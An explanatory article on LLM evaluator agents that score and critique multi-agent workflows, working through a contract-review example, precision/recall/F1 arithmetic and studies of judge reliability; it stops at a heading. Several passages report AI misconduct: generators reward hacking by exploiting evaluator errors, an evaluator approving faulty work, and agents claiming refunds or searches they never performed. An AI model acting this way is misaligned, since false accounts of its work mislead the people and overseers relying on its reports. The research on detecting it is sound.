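# LLM evaluator agents that score and critique multi-agent workflows

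## What an evaluator agent does

An evaluator agent is a language model that reads the record of a finished run by other AI agents, scores the run and writes an account of what went wrong. Those agents are language models that work through a task in steps and can call tools such as a web search or a code interpreter. Developers often divide a large task among several agents, and a failure by any one of them can spoil the result. Finding the failure by hand is slow because someone has to read everything the agents wrote to each other, so the evaluator does that reading instead. Its output can go to a person or to a second model that rewrites the system and runs it again.

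### One cycle, on a contract

Suppose a company wants to find problem clauses in its supplier contracts, such as unlimited liability, automatic renewal, or a right to terminate that only the supplier holds. It asks a language model, the *generator*, to design a *workflow*, which is a set of agents with roles, prompts, tools and links that pass results between them. This workflow has three *worker agents*. A reader splits the contract into numbered clauses with a document parser. A checker compares each clause with the company's list of risks and flags the ones that match. A writer collects the flagged clauses into a report, with a reason for each.

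The workers process a contract of forty clauses, but their report lists eight. The software that runs them saves a *trace* of the run, which contains the messages, tool calls, tool results, errors and outputs. The evaluator agent reads the trace alongside the task instructions and returns a score of 0.8 and a *critique*, its written account of what went wrong and what to change. According to the critique, the parser returned an error on the last six pages and the reader carried on without them, so the checker never received the clauses in the appendix. The generator uses the workflow, the trace and the critique to rewrite the reader's prompt so that the reader tries a second parser when the first one fails. The workers then run the new version, and the cycle repeats until the score passes a threshold or the budget runs out.

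*Mimosa Framework* (Legrand, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs this cycle on scientific computing tasks. The paper formally defines a workflow as a directed acyclic graph $W = (A, E)$, where $A$ is the set of agents and each link in $E$ carries one agent's output to another. "Acyclic" means that no output travels back to an earlier agent within a run. Each agent has its own subtask, prompt, tools and underlying model. The contract workflow is about the simplest such graph, a line from reader to checker to writer.

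The revision step has an equally compact form. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, write it as

$$\Pi_{j+1} = f(\Pi_j, \tau_j, r_j)$$

where $\Pi_j$ is the agent system in round $j$, $\tau_j$ is the sequence of observations and actions from its run, and $r_j$ is the feedback. The function $f$ stands for whatever does the revising, which in the contract example is the generator. The feedback can be a number or a text, and it can come from the outside environment or from an evaluator. Nothing in the formula requires $r_j$ to be correct. A mistaken critique enters the next version of the system by the same route as a sound one.

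Reading only the final report saves an evaluator effort, but it can miss failures that checking each step would catch. *AgentEval* (2026), a study of step-by-step evaluation, compared the approaches on 150 test cases with human annotations. A judge model detected 41% of the failures when it read only the final output and 67% when it judged every step separately, though its rate of false alarms rose from 8% to 15%. When the evaluation also took account of which steps depended on which, it detected 89% of failures with 7% false alarms. In the contract run, for example, the report looks complete, with eight clauses and a reason for each, but the parser error appears only in the trace.

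### The evaluator's score and the benchmark's result

Suppose a lawyer has marked ten problem clauses in the same contract. This list is the *reference answer*. A *benchmark scorer*, an ordinary program separate from the evaluator agent, compares the workflow's report with it. Six of the eight reported clauses are on the lawyer's list, so the workflow raised two false alarms and missed four clauses. Two of the missed clauses were in the lost appendix, and the checker read the other two but did not flag them. These counts give precision, recall and F1, the usual measures of how much of a report is right and how much of the reference answer it covers.

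The evaluator's 0.8, by contrast, is a model's judgement after reading the trace and isn't calculated from a count of clauses. The critique was right about the appendix but omitted the two false alarms and the other two missed clauses. The workflow found 60% of the problem clauses, so it would be wrong to read 0.8 as the share it found.

In the system that Legrand and colleagues built, the two quantities are separate by design. Their evaluator gives each run four marks between 0 and 1, for alignment with the goal, collaboration between the agents, quality of the output and plausibility of the answer. The overall score is the average:

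$$J = \tfrac{1}{4}(g + c + q + a)$$

The search for a better workflow stops early once this average reaches 0.9. A run with marks of 0.9, 1.0, 0.95 and 0.8 averages about 0.91, which is enough to end the search. Its answer may still be wrong, because three of the marks measure things other than correctness, and without a reference answer the fourth measures only whether the answer is internally consistent and suits the field. The paper acknowledges the risk of rewarding plausible but false answers.

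The team tested the system on ScienceAgentBench, a benchmark of 102 data-analysis tasks taken from published research. The benchmark's scripts compare the agents' output with known correct results to decide whether a task is solved, and they do not use the evaluator's scores. The best success rate was 43.1%. Legrand and colleagues state that the evaluator is accurate enough in direction to drive the search, but they leave measuring how closely its scores track success on the benchmark to future work. Until someone measures that, their claim is an assumption, because a search can settle on workflows that the evaluator scores highly but that do not solve more tasks.

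Giving the evaluator a reference answer makes its judgements more accurate. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested this on ten mathematics questions with GPT-4, then among the strongest models, presenting each pair of answers in both orders. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 judgements with the default prompt, and in 3 of 20 when the prompt included a reference solution. The sample is tiny and the model is old, but they found that GPT-4 could solve at least some of these problems when asked separately, and concluded that the wrong answers in the prompt had misled it.

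Benchmark scorers also miss errors. A program that matches clause numbers against the lawyer's list will give full credit to a report that flags clause 12 for an absurd reason, while an evaluator that reads the reason may give it a lower score. A gap between the two scores therefore does not by itself show which one is wrong. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compares benchmark scorers with evaluators on tau2-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, and uses human judgement to check what each misses.

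### What the scores are for

The harm a wrong score does depends on how the score is used. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out digital work, notes that checks on an agent's work can support a decision that the work is complete, measure its quality, or provide a diagnosis that guides later work. For workflows that a generator can rewrite, the important distinction is between reporting quality, choosing among candidate workflows, and giving feedback for revision.

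In reporting, the company wants to know how well its contract workflow performs, so the evaluator scores a batch of runs and somebody reads the figures. If the evaluator is too generous, the figures are too high and the company may trust the workflow more than it should, but the workflow itself doesn't change. The mistake is also fairly easy to correct. *READY or Not* (2026), which discusses testing agents before deployment, points out that developers can apply an updated evaluator to the saved record of a run without running the agents again, provided the record holds enough evidence.

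When an evaluator is used to choose between workflows, its score decides which one is kept. *HierFlow* (2026), which describes a method for searching through possible workflows, includes a prompt for such an evaluator. The evaluator receives a candidate part of a workflow, along with its inputs and its outputs or errors. It scores the part from 0 to 10 on correctness of the output, expected form of the inputs and outputs, reliability, and usefulness of the output. The evaluator is not allowed to propose improvements.

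Choosing the workflow with the highest score favors workflows that the evaluator has overrated. For example, the generator might write ten contract workflows that each deserve a score of 0.60. If the evaluator's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.10, the average of the ten scores will be about right, but the highest will on average be near 0.75. The company keeps that workflow and believes it is much better than it is. If the candidates differ in quality, an ordinary workflow with a lucky score can displace a better one. In a search that replaces its best-scoring workflow only when a new one scores higher, as in the system of Legrand and colleagues, one lucky score can block real improvements for many rounds.

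When an evaluator gives feedback for revision, its written comments matter as well as its scores. *EvoMAS* (2026) is a system that adjusts its workflow during a task. Its evaluator can search the web to check facts, and it returns a written comment with a reward of 1 or 0. Anthropic described a similar loop in a March 2026 engineering post, but its "generator" writes a web page or an application instead of a workflow. For web pages, the evaluator opened the page in a browser and tried it out. It then scored design quality, originality, craft and functionality, and wrote a detailed critique for the next version. The loop ran for 5 to 15 rounds.

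An error at this point changes the workflow itself. Suppose the evaluator classifies an automatic-renewal clause in the report as harmless, although the lawyer had marked it. The critique calls the clause a false alarm, so the generator deletes automatic renewal from the checker's list of risks. The next report is shorter, and the evaluator, repeating its error, gives it a higher score. From then on, the workflow misses renewal clauses in every contract it reads. The cycle can't detect the mistake because the model that made it also checks the repair. A generator may even come to exploit such errors, raising its score without doing the task better, which researchers call reward hacking.

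An evaluator can also do damage by letting faults through. In early runs of the application builder at Anthropic, the evaluator found real faults, then reasoned that they were minor and approved the work anyway. In a report, such leniency would inflate a score, but in a revision loop it also deprives the generator of the feedback it needs to fix the fault. The engineer reduced the problem over several rounds of reading the evaluator's logs, finding judgements to disagree with and rewriting the prompt, but the evaluator still missed some bugs.

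### Where the arrangement came from

In 2023, researchers began to systematically study using one large language model (LLM) to evaluate another's work. Zheng and colleagues called this "LLM-as-a-judge" and tested it on chatbot answers. GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. It also explained its verdicts, which made the method attractive for more than ranking chatbots, because explanations can be used to improve the next attempt.

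Other researchers put that possibility to use in the same year. In the simplest version, a single model drafted an answer, wrote feedback on it and revised it, with no further training. *Reflexion* (2023) split the work among three models: an actor that attempted the task, an evaluator that scored the attempt, and a third model that used the score and the record of the attempt to write a critique for the next try. The actor kept trying until the evaluator judged an attempt correct. Many later evaluators return both the score and the critique.

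An agent's work may be spread across files, commands and intermediate results, unlike a chatbot's answer, which fits on a page. To evaluate such work, *Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao et al., 2024) gives the judge the abilities of an agent. The paper tests this judge on 55 software tasks with 365 separate requirements, so a verdict can show how far a system got as well as whether it finished. The judge's verdicts matched the consensus of three human experts about 90% of the time, compared with 70% for an ordinary model judge. The paper presents the method as a source of reward signals for self-improving systems, which is the role the evaluator plays in the contract cycle.

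By late 2026, model-based scoring is common. A survey by Xu and colleagues lists 79 benchmarks for work agents. Of these, 36 use a language model for at least part of the scoring, and in three of those the judge is an agent that gathers its own evidence. The evaluators in these benchmarks report quality, but the survey also describes several methods that use feedback from runs to revise prompts, workflow graphs or the code that controls the agents.

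## Calculating precision, recall and F1 for a workflow run

Precision, recall and F1 all come from three counts. In the contract example, the six reported clauses that were on the lawyer's list are true positives (TP). The two false alarms are false positives (FP), and the four missed clauses are false negatives (FN). The formulas are

$$P = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad R = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

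so precision is 6/8 = 0.75, recall is 6/10 = 0.60 and F1 is 12/18 = 0.67. F1 is a harmonic mean, which stays closer to the lower of its two inputs than an ordinary average does. A workflow that flagged all forty clauses would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.25. The ordinary average of those is about 0.63, but the F1 is only 0.40.

None of these formulas includes the 28 harmless clauses that the workflow correctly left alone. Including them would give the workflow an accuracy of 85% (34 of 40 clauses), but a workflow that reported nothing would have an accuracy of 75% and an F1 of zero.

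### Deciding what counts as a match

Before counting, someone has to decide when a reported item matches a reference item. Suppose the lawyer marked clause 17, which renews the contract automatically, but the workflow reported clause 18, which sets the deadline for stopping the renewal, and commented that the contract renews itself. A scorer that compares clause numbers records a false alarm and a miss, while one that compares the problems described records a match. With the match, there are seven true positives, one false alarm and three misses, so precision rises to 0.88, recall to 0.70 and F1 from 0.67 to 0.78. Improving F1 that much by changing the agents' prompts could take an engineer a week.

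The effect can be much larger. Rao, Jalalypour and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Literature Extraction Augments Targeted Protein Degradation Databases*, describe a system that reads papers about drugs that make cells destroy a chosen protein, and extracts a record of each laboratory measurement. They also checked an existing database, PROTAC-DB, against records that experts made from the same papers. The database's F1 was 0.00 when a match required five fields to agree (the compound, the protein it destroys, the enzyme it recruits, the assay type and the cell line), and 0.69 when a match required only the first three. Most of the database's entries don't give the assay type or the cell line, so they couldn't match under the stricter rule. Which figure is fair depends on whether the database's users need those two fields.

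Free text is harder to compare than clause numbers or cell lines, so a language model often judges whether two items match. *DRFLOW* (Khondaker, Li et al., 2026) tests whether agents can work out, from a company's documents and messages, the procedure an employee should follow, for example to get a new post approved. A model decides which predicted steps correspond to steps in the reference procedure. When three people made 250 of these decisions, all three agreed on only 57%, though at least two agreed on 98%. F1 scores based on the human decisions had a correlation of 0.88 with those based on the model's. This is good support for using the model to rank agents but weaker support for the scores themselves, because a model could be more lenient than people on every task and still correlate with them this well.

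Doubtful matches can also receive partial credit. In *RubricRAG*, Dhole (2026) compares grading criteria written by a model with criteria written by human experts, giving each pair a similarity between 0 and 1. Precision is the average similarity between each generated criterion and its nearest reference criterion, and recall is the average similarity between each reference criterion and its nearest generated criterion. If clause 18 received half credit in the contract example, precision would be 6.5/8 = 0.81, recall 0.65 and F1 0.72. However, several generated items can get credit for matching the same reference item. A list that repeated one correct criterion ten times would have perfect precision, so Dhole measures redundancy separately. A scorer for contract reports could avoid this problem by letting each clause on the lawyer's list match only once.

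### What to count, and whether order matters

Findings in the final report are the natural thing to count in the contract workflow, but the formulas work for anything that can appear on two lists. *Graph2Eval* (2025), a method for generating test tasks for agents, applies them to the text that an answer shares with the reference answer. Khondaker and colleagues count steps in a procedure. Developers who want to know how a workflow reached its answer can count tool calls instead. Precision is then the share of the agents' calls that were expected, and recall is the share of the expected calls that the agents made.

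Erdur, Scholz and colleagues (2026) measured tool calls this way in *Agentic Large Language Models for Training-Free Neuro-Radiological Image Analysis*. Their agents answer questions about brain scans by choosing among 24 tools, which align images, outline tumours and measure volumes. Each test question comes with an expected set of tool calls and an expected answer. The team ignored the order of the calls because valid runs can make them in different orders. For example, an agent can look up the criteria for judging a tumour's response to treatment before or after outlining the tumour.

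Their results show that the extra steps behind low precision can damage the output as well as waste effort. On questions about a single scan, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had a recall of about 0.98 but a precision of only 0.83 when the agents called one another as tools. Agents in this arrangement often repeated preparation steps, such as removing the skull from an image that no longer had one, which altered the image and made the tumour outlines worse. Gemini's answers were 86% accurate in this arrangement and 97% accurate when each agent handed over control, with its full history, to the next.

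High scores on tool calls did not guarantee correct answers either. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 made exactly the expected calls in 64 runs, but in 17 of them the answer was not fully accurate. The team attributes this to the tools, since an agent that correctly calls an imperfect tumour-outlining program still gets an imperfect outline. A generator needs to distinguish tool errors from calling errors, because rewriting the prompts of agents that already make the right calls will not repair a tool.

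Order should count when changing it would change the result. Suppose the contract workflow's expected calls are to parse the contract, split it into clauses, load the list of risks and compare. A run that loads the list of risks first still works, but one that compares before parsing cannot. If order is ignored, both runs have perfect precision and recall. *FLOWSCOUT* (Hao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a score that accounts for order. It takes the longest series of calls that appears in the same order in both the run and the reference, with identical tools and arguments, and divides its length by the length of the longer log. Missing and redundant calls both lower the score. But the harmless run and the broken run each score 3/4, because each has one call out of place. Separating them requires information about which steps depend on which.

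Khondaker and colleagues exclude step order from F1 and report it as a separate score, calculated only over the steps that match. The order score therefore has to be read alongside recall. Their simplest agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, scored 70 out of 100 for order but under 14 for F1, because it found few of the required steps but put most of those in the right sequence.

### Scoring an answer together with its evidence

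A correct answer with no support may be a lucky guess. HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark from 2018, therefore asks for the sentences that support an answer as well as the answer itself, and its joint F1 combines the two. The scorer compares the words of the answer with the reference answer, and the cited sentences with a list of supporting facts. It then multiplies the two precisions, multiplies the two recalls, and calculates F1 from the products:

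$$P_{joint} = P_{ans}\,P_{sup}, \qquad R_{joint} = R_{ans}\,R_{sup}, \qquad F_{joint} = \frac{2\,P_{joint}\,R_{joint}}{P_{joint}+R_{joint}}$$

Suppose the question is where a film's director comes from, and the reference answer is "New Zealand". The workflow answers "born in New Zealand". Two of its four words are in the reference answer and no reference words are missing, so precision is 0.5, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.67. The reference also lists two supporting sentences, one naming the director and one giving the birthplace, and the workflow cites only the second. Precision for the evidence is therefore 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67. The joint precision is 0.5 × 1 and the joint recall is 1 × 0.5, so the joint F1 is 0.5.

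The joint F1 can't be worked out from the two F1 scores alone. Two scores of 0.67 can combine to 0.50, but they combine to 0.40 if the answer and the evidence both have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. A joint F1 also tends to be lower than either of its parts, which matters when reading a figure such as the 49.7% that *Inherit-MAS* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports for its workflows on HotpotQA.

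### Combining many runs

To score its workflow on many contracts, a company can either average the F1 scores or pool the counts. Suppose a second contract has a single problem clause, which the workflow finds without any false alarms, for an F1 of 1. Averaging this with the first contract's 0.67 gives 0.83. Pooling the counts gives seven true positives, two false alarms and four misses, for an F1 of 0.70. Averaging weights the two contracts equally, while pooling weights every clause equally, so the longer contract largely determines the pooled score.

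Rao and colleagues report a pooled F1 of 0.63 and an average F1 of 0.81 across individual papers for their system before they improved its extraction prompt. The average is useful for judging how the system does on a typical paper, while the pooled figure is better for someone building a database, who cares about the share of all records that end up in it.

Averaging can also produce what looks like an arithmetic mistake in a table. Khondaker and colleagues' simplest agent, running on GPT-5.2, had an average precision of 9.79 and an average recall of 24.52, on a scale of 0 to 100. Putting those averages into the formula gives an F1 of 13.99, but the published figure is 12.16. Both are correct, because the team calculated F1 for each task and then averaged the scores, which generally gives a different result from calculating F1 from the average precision and recall.

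Contracts with no problem clauses need a separate scoring rule. If the workflow correctly flags nothing, precision and recall are both zero divided by zero. Scorers commonly count such a run as perfect or exclude it. In a batch of mostly clean contracts, that choice can change the average more than any revision to the workflow.

Precision and recall can be simpler when each question gets one answer. *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* (2026), which tests how well agents use stored memories, defines precision as the share of the agent's answers that were correct, and recall as the share of all questions that it answered correctly. An agent that attempts 80 of 100 questions and gets 60 right has a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.60, the same as the contract workflow. If it attempts all 100, precision, recall and F1 all equal its accuracy.

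### What each number suggests to a generator

A generator can start by comparing precision and recall to decide what to change. Low recall suggests that the workflow isn't searching enough. The contract workflow might need a second parser, or a separate pass through the contract for each type of risk. Low precision suggests that the workflow isn't checking its findings enough, and the generator might add an agent that rereads every flagged clause and drops the ones it cannot justify. A wider search tends to lower precision by adding false alarms, and a stricter check tends to lower recall by dropping some real problems.

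Recall alone doesn't locate the fault. The parser error caused only two of the contract workflow's four misses. If it had caused all four, recall would still be 0.60 but the best repair would be different, so the generator needs the trace as well as the score.

An experiment by Khondaker and colleagues also shows how unreliable a clue low recall can be. Their main agent has a component that looks for gaps in the evidence and proposes further searches. On 15 tasks, removing this component lowered average precision by about 6 points and average recall by only about 2.5, even though its purpose is to find missing evidence. With GPT-5.2, recall rose from 65 to 71 without the component, while precision fell from 55 to 48. Fifteen tasks are too few to settle much, but evidently a component for finding missing material can also keep an agent from adding steps that don't belong. When recall is low,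 a generator should treat more searching as a guess to test in the next run.

Some systems already give these scores to the model that revises the workflow. In *MULTILOOP*, Gottesman, Yona and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent repeatedly improve a multi-agent system for hard research questions on the web. Each round, the agent received the F1, precision and recall of every earlier version, the share of questions each version answered perfectly (naming every correct item and no wrong ones), and the latest traces and expected answers. None of the starting systems had solved any of the ten training questions, so the share of perfect answers would begin at or near zero and could stay there through several useful changes, whereas precision and recall can show partial progress. After ten rounds, the share of perfect answers on 890 separate test questions had risen from 67.3% to 71.9%. How much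 the three scores contributed is unknown, because Gottesman and colleagues did not test the agent without them.

### What F1 hides

F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, although the errors behind them seldom cost the same. If the workflow raises a false alarm, the lawyer spends a few minutes reading a harmless clause. If it misses an unlimited liability clause, the company might lose more than the contract is worth. Very different reports on the same contract can nevertheless have the same F1:

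| Clauses reported | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 8 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

A lawyer who plans to check every flagged clause would almost certainly want the report with twenty, while a company that sends the report straight to its suppliers might prefer the one with five. Instructing a generator only to raise F1 doesn't favor either report.

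The last column uses a weighted version of the formula,

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,PR}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

in which a $\beta$ above 1 favors recall. With $\beta = 2$ the report with twenty clauses comes out well ahead. The weight still applies to all misses alike, so overlooking unlimited liability costs the same as overlooking an awkward notice period. If the company knows roughly what each type of error costs, adding up those costs is better than any version of F1. At a minimum, the evaluator should pass on precision and recall separately, with the list of errors behind them.

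### Scoring the evaluator with the same formulas

Researchers also use precision and recall to measure how well an evaluator detects failures. The items are then whole runs, or steps within them, and a person's verdicts serve as the reference. Suppose the lawyer reads the records of 50 runs and finds that 20 failed. The evaluator reports 16 failures and is right about 12, so its precision is 0.75 and its recall is 0.60. These figures match the contract workflow's, but they describe how well the evaluator detects failures, not how well the workflow performs. An evaluator can catch nearly every failure in a poor workflow or miss the few failures in a good one.

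Published figures for evaluators are easy to mistake for figures for workflows. *PQR* (2026), which generates questions that make shopping assistants fail, reports a precision of 78% and a recall of 82%. Those figures measure how often its evaluator agreed with three experts about what was wrong with an assistant's answers, not how good the assistants were.

Precision and recall also depend on which verdict counts as positive. *AgentRewardBench* (2025), a test of models that judge web agents, measures how well they identify successful runs. If a judge approves a run that failed, that is a false positive and lowers its precision. The benchmark treats precision as the main measure because developers may use the approved runs to train new agents, and a failed run among them would teach the wrong behavior. If the benchmark instead measured how well judges detect failures, the same mistake would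 be a false negative and would lower recall.

The best method in *AgentEval* had a recall of 89% and a false positive rate of 7%. The false positive rate is the share of sound work that the evaluator wrongly flagged, so it does not mean that 93% of its warnings were correct. If 100 of 1,000 runs had failed, an evaluator with those rates would catch 89 of them and raise 63 false alarms among the other 900, giving a precision of 59%. If only 20 had failed, precision would be about 21%, or roughly four false alarms for every real failure it caught.

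### Why recall needs a reference list

The lawyer can check precision after the fact by rereading the eight reported clauses and deciding which ones are real problems. Recall also depends on the problem clauses that nobody reported, so someone has to go through the whole contract and list every problem in it.

An evaluator agent could read the contract too, but it can only add the problems it notices. If it confirms the six correct findings and spots two of the four misses, it knows of eight problem clauses and can conclude only that recall is at most 6/8, or 0.75. The true recall is 6/10, or 0.60. Any exact value for recall is a guess without a complete list of the problem clauses.

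The work by Rao and colleagues shows that recall takes more work to measure than precision. Their system found hundreds of records that the existing databases lacked. Experts checked a random sample of 140 against the source papers and found 125 correct, which gave an estimate of precision without a complete list of correct records. To measure recall, two annotators had to read 22 papers in full and record every measurement in the text and tables. A company could similarly have its lawyer read a random sample of contracts in full, then use the recall on that sample as an estimate for the rest.

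Even a carefully made reference list can contain errors. When the system's output disagreed with the annotations, the team rechecked the papers, sometimes found that the system was right, and corrected about 5% of the expert records. These corrections were legitimate, but this way of finding errors somewhat favors the system, because it catches annotation errors that had lowered the system's score but can't catch measurements that both the annotators and the system missed. Using an incomplete database as the reference would be worse. PROTAC-DB contains only 62% of the records that the experts found, so if a system found any of the others, they would be counted as false positives.

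### Where the numbers come from in working systems

A natural design would have an evaluator agent give the generator precision, recall and F1 along with a written critique. In the closest published systems, code does the arithmetic and a model writes the comments. *EvoAgentX* (2025), a framework for building and revising workflows, has one evaluator that calculates scores from labeled answers and another, a language model, that gives qualitative assessments. *AgentSense* (Guo, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that assigns data-collection tasks to people around a city. Its evaluator agent calls external tools to measure coverage and spending, then reports those measurements with a ranked list of suggested changes, such as sending a particular worker through a neglected area. It does not report precision or recall.

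The best documented system that combines precision, recall and F1 with written feedback is the one Rao and colleagues used to improve their extraction prompt. An agent called the Extractor reads a paper and produces records, which the system compares with expert annotations. Fixed rules determine whether compound names and measured values match. When other terms differ, such as two names for the same cell line, a separate model classifies them as matching or not, and experts reviewed every classification that entered the final results. The system calculates the scores from the resulting counts instead of having a model estimate them, although the separate model's decisions about synonyms affect those counts.

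If average precision and recall are both at least 0.9, the process stops. Otherwise, a second agent, the Analyst, receives each paper that fell short, along with the expert records and the lists of false alarms and misses, and writes a short diagnosis. A third agent, the Refiner, combines the diagnoses and revises the prompt. It may add or change at most two sentences per round and may not mention anything specific to one paper, because a prompt containing the answers for a few papers would not help with the rest. One resulting rule was that the Extractor should match each value in a table with the compound and cell line in the same row.

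The team had only seven annotated papers, so it ran the process seven times, each time leaving out a different paper for testing. Pooled over the papers left out, precision rose from 0.79 to 0.96, recall from 0.52 to 1.00 and F1 from 0.63 to 0.98. Another method of improving prompts reached an F1 of 0.91 with a similar number of model calls. The 0.98 is probably somewhat optimistic, as the team acknowledges, because the team chose its final prompt by its score on one of those same papers. A better test used 15 papers on a related class of drugs, none of which had played a part in the process. F1 was at least 0.93 with only the name of the drug class changed in the prompt. The Refiner rewrites a single agent's instructions but, unlike the generator in the contract example, it cannot add agents or change the links between them.

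## Scores that no measurement supports

In the system that Rao and colleagues built, code calculated precision and recall from lists of matches that a person could inspect. An evaluator agent may return "precision 0.90" without any such list, and a generator will act on the number whether or not the list exists.

### Figures written without counting

A language model asked for the precision of a report will usually give a number, whether or not it has compared the report with anything. It predicts the digits as it predicts any other text, and 0.85 is likely to follow the word "precision". Prompts that list precision, recall and F1 as fields make this worse, because the model has to fill every field.

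Simple arithmetic exposes many invented figures. The contract workflow reported eight clauses, so its precision must be a multiple of 1/8. It could be 0.75 or 0.875, but not 0.80 or 0.90. The lawyer's list has ten clauses, so recall must be a multiple of 1/10. The two scores must also imply the same number of correct clauses. A precision of 0.75 means six correct clauses and a recall of 0.70 means seven, so one report can't have both if each clause matches only once. F1 then follows from the other two. If precision is 0.90 and recall is 0.60,

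$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.90 \times 0.60}{0.90 + 0.60} = 0.72$$

and an evaluator that returns 0.75, the ordinary average, has got at least one of the three numbers wrong.

*Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (2023) turns this idea into a general method. A program tries every possible number of true positives and works out which numbers of true negatives would produce each reported score. If no whole number fits all the scores, they are inconsistent. In one example with 1,000 positive and 6,000 negative cases, an accuracy of 0.6801 fits the other two reported scores, but 0.6811 does not. *mlscorecheck* (2023) describes a software package that runs such tests. For the contract, the program would only have to try nine possibilities, from zero to eight correct clauses.

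The checks have to suit the scoring method. The rule about eighths doesn't hold if the evaluator gives partial credit, and an F1 averaged over several contracts may not match the formula. With a hundred or more reported items, any two-decimal precision score is possible. An evaluator could also write 0.75, 0.60 and 0.67 without reading the report, and those scores would pass every check above because they are consistent with each other.

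It is safer for the model to identify matches and for code to do the arithmetic. In *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions whose answers are lists, a program pairs the items in an answer with items in the reference, a model marks each pair correct or incorrect, and code counts the marks. The model may misjudge a pair, but anyone who doubts the score can check the individual verdicts.

Erdur and colleagues divide the work similarly when they score free-text answers about brain scans. A model extracts the values from each answer, scripts compare them with the expected values, and a person reviews 30% of the cases. For the contract, the evaluator could return one row per reported clause, with the matching clause from the lawyer's list, or "none" if there is no match.

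### Work that the agents only say they did

Careful counting doesn't help if the evaluator gives credit for work that never happened. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) describes a case from a simulated company in which an agent had to say whether a page involving an employee named Jamie had appeared in the company's wiki on a certain day. The page existed, but the agent never opened it. It answered that there was no such page, citing a meeting and a different wiki page.

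Flynt gave the question and the agent's answer to two models and asked for a rating. Kimi-K2.6 gave 0.90 and credited the agent with checking "all Confluence activity on that date" (Confluence is the wiki software). ChatGPT-5.5 gave 0.85. Flynt's own scoring program gave the answer 0 and the search 0.273. It compares the answer with the company's records and the trace with a list of places the agent should have looked.

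The two judges had neither the trace nor a reference answer, so they had no evidence that contradicted the agent. The case shows how a judge can give an agent credit for a search that it described fluently but did not run. Because it is a single case chosen as an illustration, it provides little evidence about evaluators that do read traces.

Careful instructions can't make up for missing evidence. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), a judge saw only a customer's goal and the agent's final reply. Its false-alarm rate was 33%, even though it was instructed not to treat its inability to verify a claim as evidence of a fault. Judges that see only the answer can therefore be too harsh as well as too generous.

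Reading the trace doesn't fully solve the problem, because the agent's claims are in the trace too. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 9,876 runs on tau2-bench, the customer-service benchmark. Of the 1,730 failed runs, 616 ended with the agent telling the customer it had done something, such as issuing a refund, when the records showed otherwise. Advani asked five judge models to tell a sample of these false successes from real ones, using five different prompts. Judges were scored on the probability that they found a random false success more suspicious than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. No combination of model and prompt scored above 0.65, even when the prompt included the full task specification.

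Advani attributes this to confident closing messages. Runs with phrases such as "successfully updated" received completion scores 0.27 to 0.36 higher, whatever the outcome. But the judges still did no better than 0.65 with a prompt that included only the customer's requests and the tool outputs, and nothing the agent had written, so confident language is probably only part of the problem. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are well behind current models, so newer ones may do better.

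Benchmarks that use model judges can also contain unsupported scores. *OmniStepBench* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) tested 42 models in 9,218 runs and found that its judge sometimes gave points for empty outputs, for runs in which the agent did nothing substantial, and for runs without the required files. Fixed rules flagged suspicious scores, and a second judge from a different model family checked each one against the trace and the files. As a result, the team set 143 scores to zero. There may be more unsupported scores, because the second judge reviewed only the scores that the rules flagged.

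One remedy is to require evidence for each score. Legrand and colleagues built an evaluator that must cite specific items from the trace, such as an error log or the location of a saved value. Code can confirm that a cited item exists, but deciding whether it justifies the score still takes judgment. In the contract run, giving the reader agent full marks would require a trace entry showing that the parser had returned every page, but the trace shows the parser's error instead.

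When a task leaves a result that a program can inspect, the evaluator doesn't need to rely on the agent's account. *AutoBuddy* (2026), a test of office agents, compares the changes in a simulated workplace with the changes the task required. It also uses the trace to measure what share of the necessary records the agent read. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared this kind of check with a model judge on 120 computer tasks. A program that inspected the application's final state agreed with human verdicts on 113 tasks, and the judge agreed on 95. The gap was larger for tasks with heavy terminal use, where the judge could see only part of the output. A program can't check the contract report this way, because deciding whether a clause is risky takes judgment.

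### Letting the evaluator check claims with tools

An evaluator with tools can investigate some of the claims that a program can't check. The evaluator in *EvoMAS* can search the web and has a tool for working through an analysis step by step. Its instructions are to use its tools whenever a claim needs checking, judge only the current subtask, and give a partly correct result a 0 with an explanation of what is missing. An evaluator for contracts would need a document parser to open the last six pages itself and find the clauses that the reader agent lost.

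The paper doesn't test the evaluator without its tools, so how much they help is unknown. In the main experiments, the component that assembles the workflows learns from benchmark success rather than from the evaluator's verdicts, partly to avoid optimizing for verdicts that may be wrong.

A separate experiment added those verdicts to the training signal. Success on the middle level of GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step questions for AI assistants, rose from 14.2% to 28.6%, but success on the easiest level did not change. The two percentages match two and four correct answers out of fourteen, so the improvement may amount to two questions.

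The evaluator's own tool calls also need a trace. Without one, its claim to have checked a fact is no better supported than an agent's claim to have read the contract.

### Numbers supplied by the software

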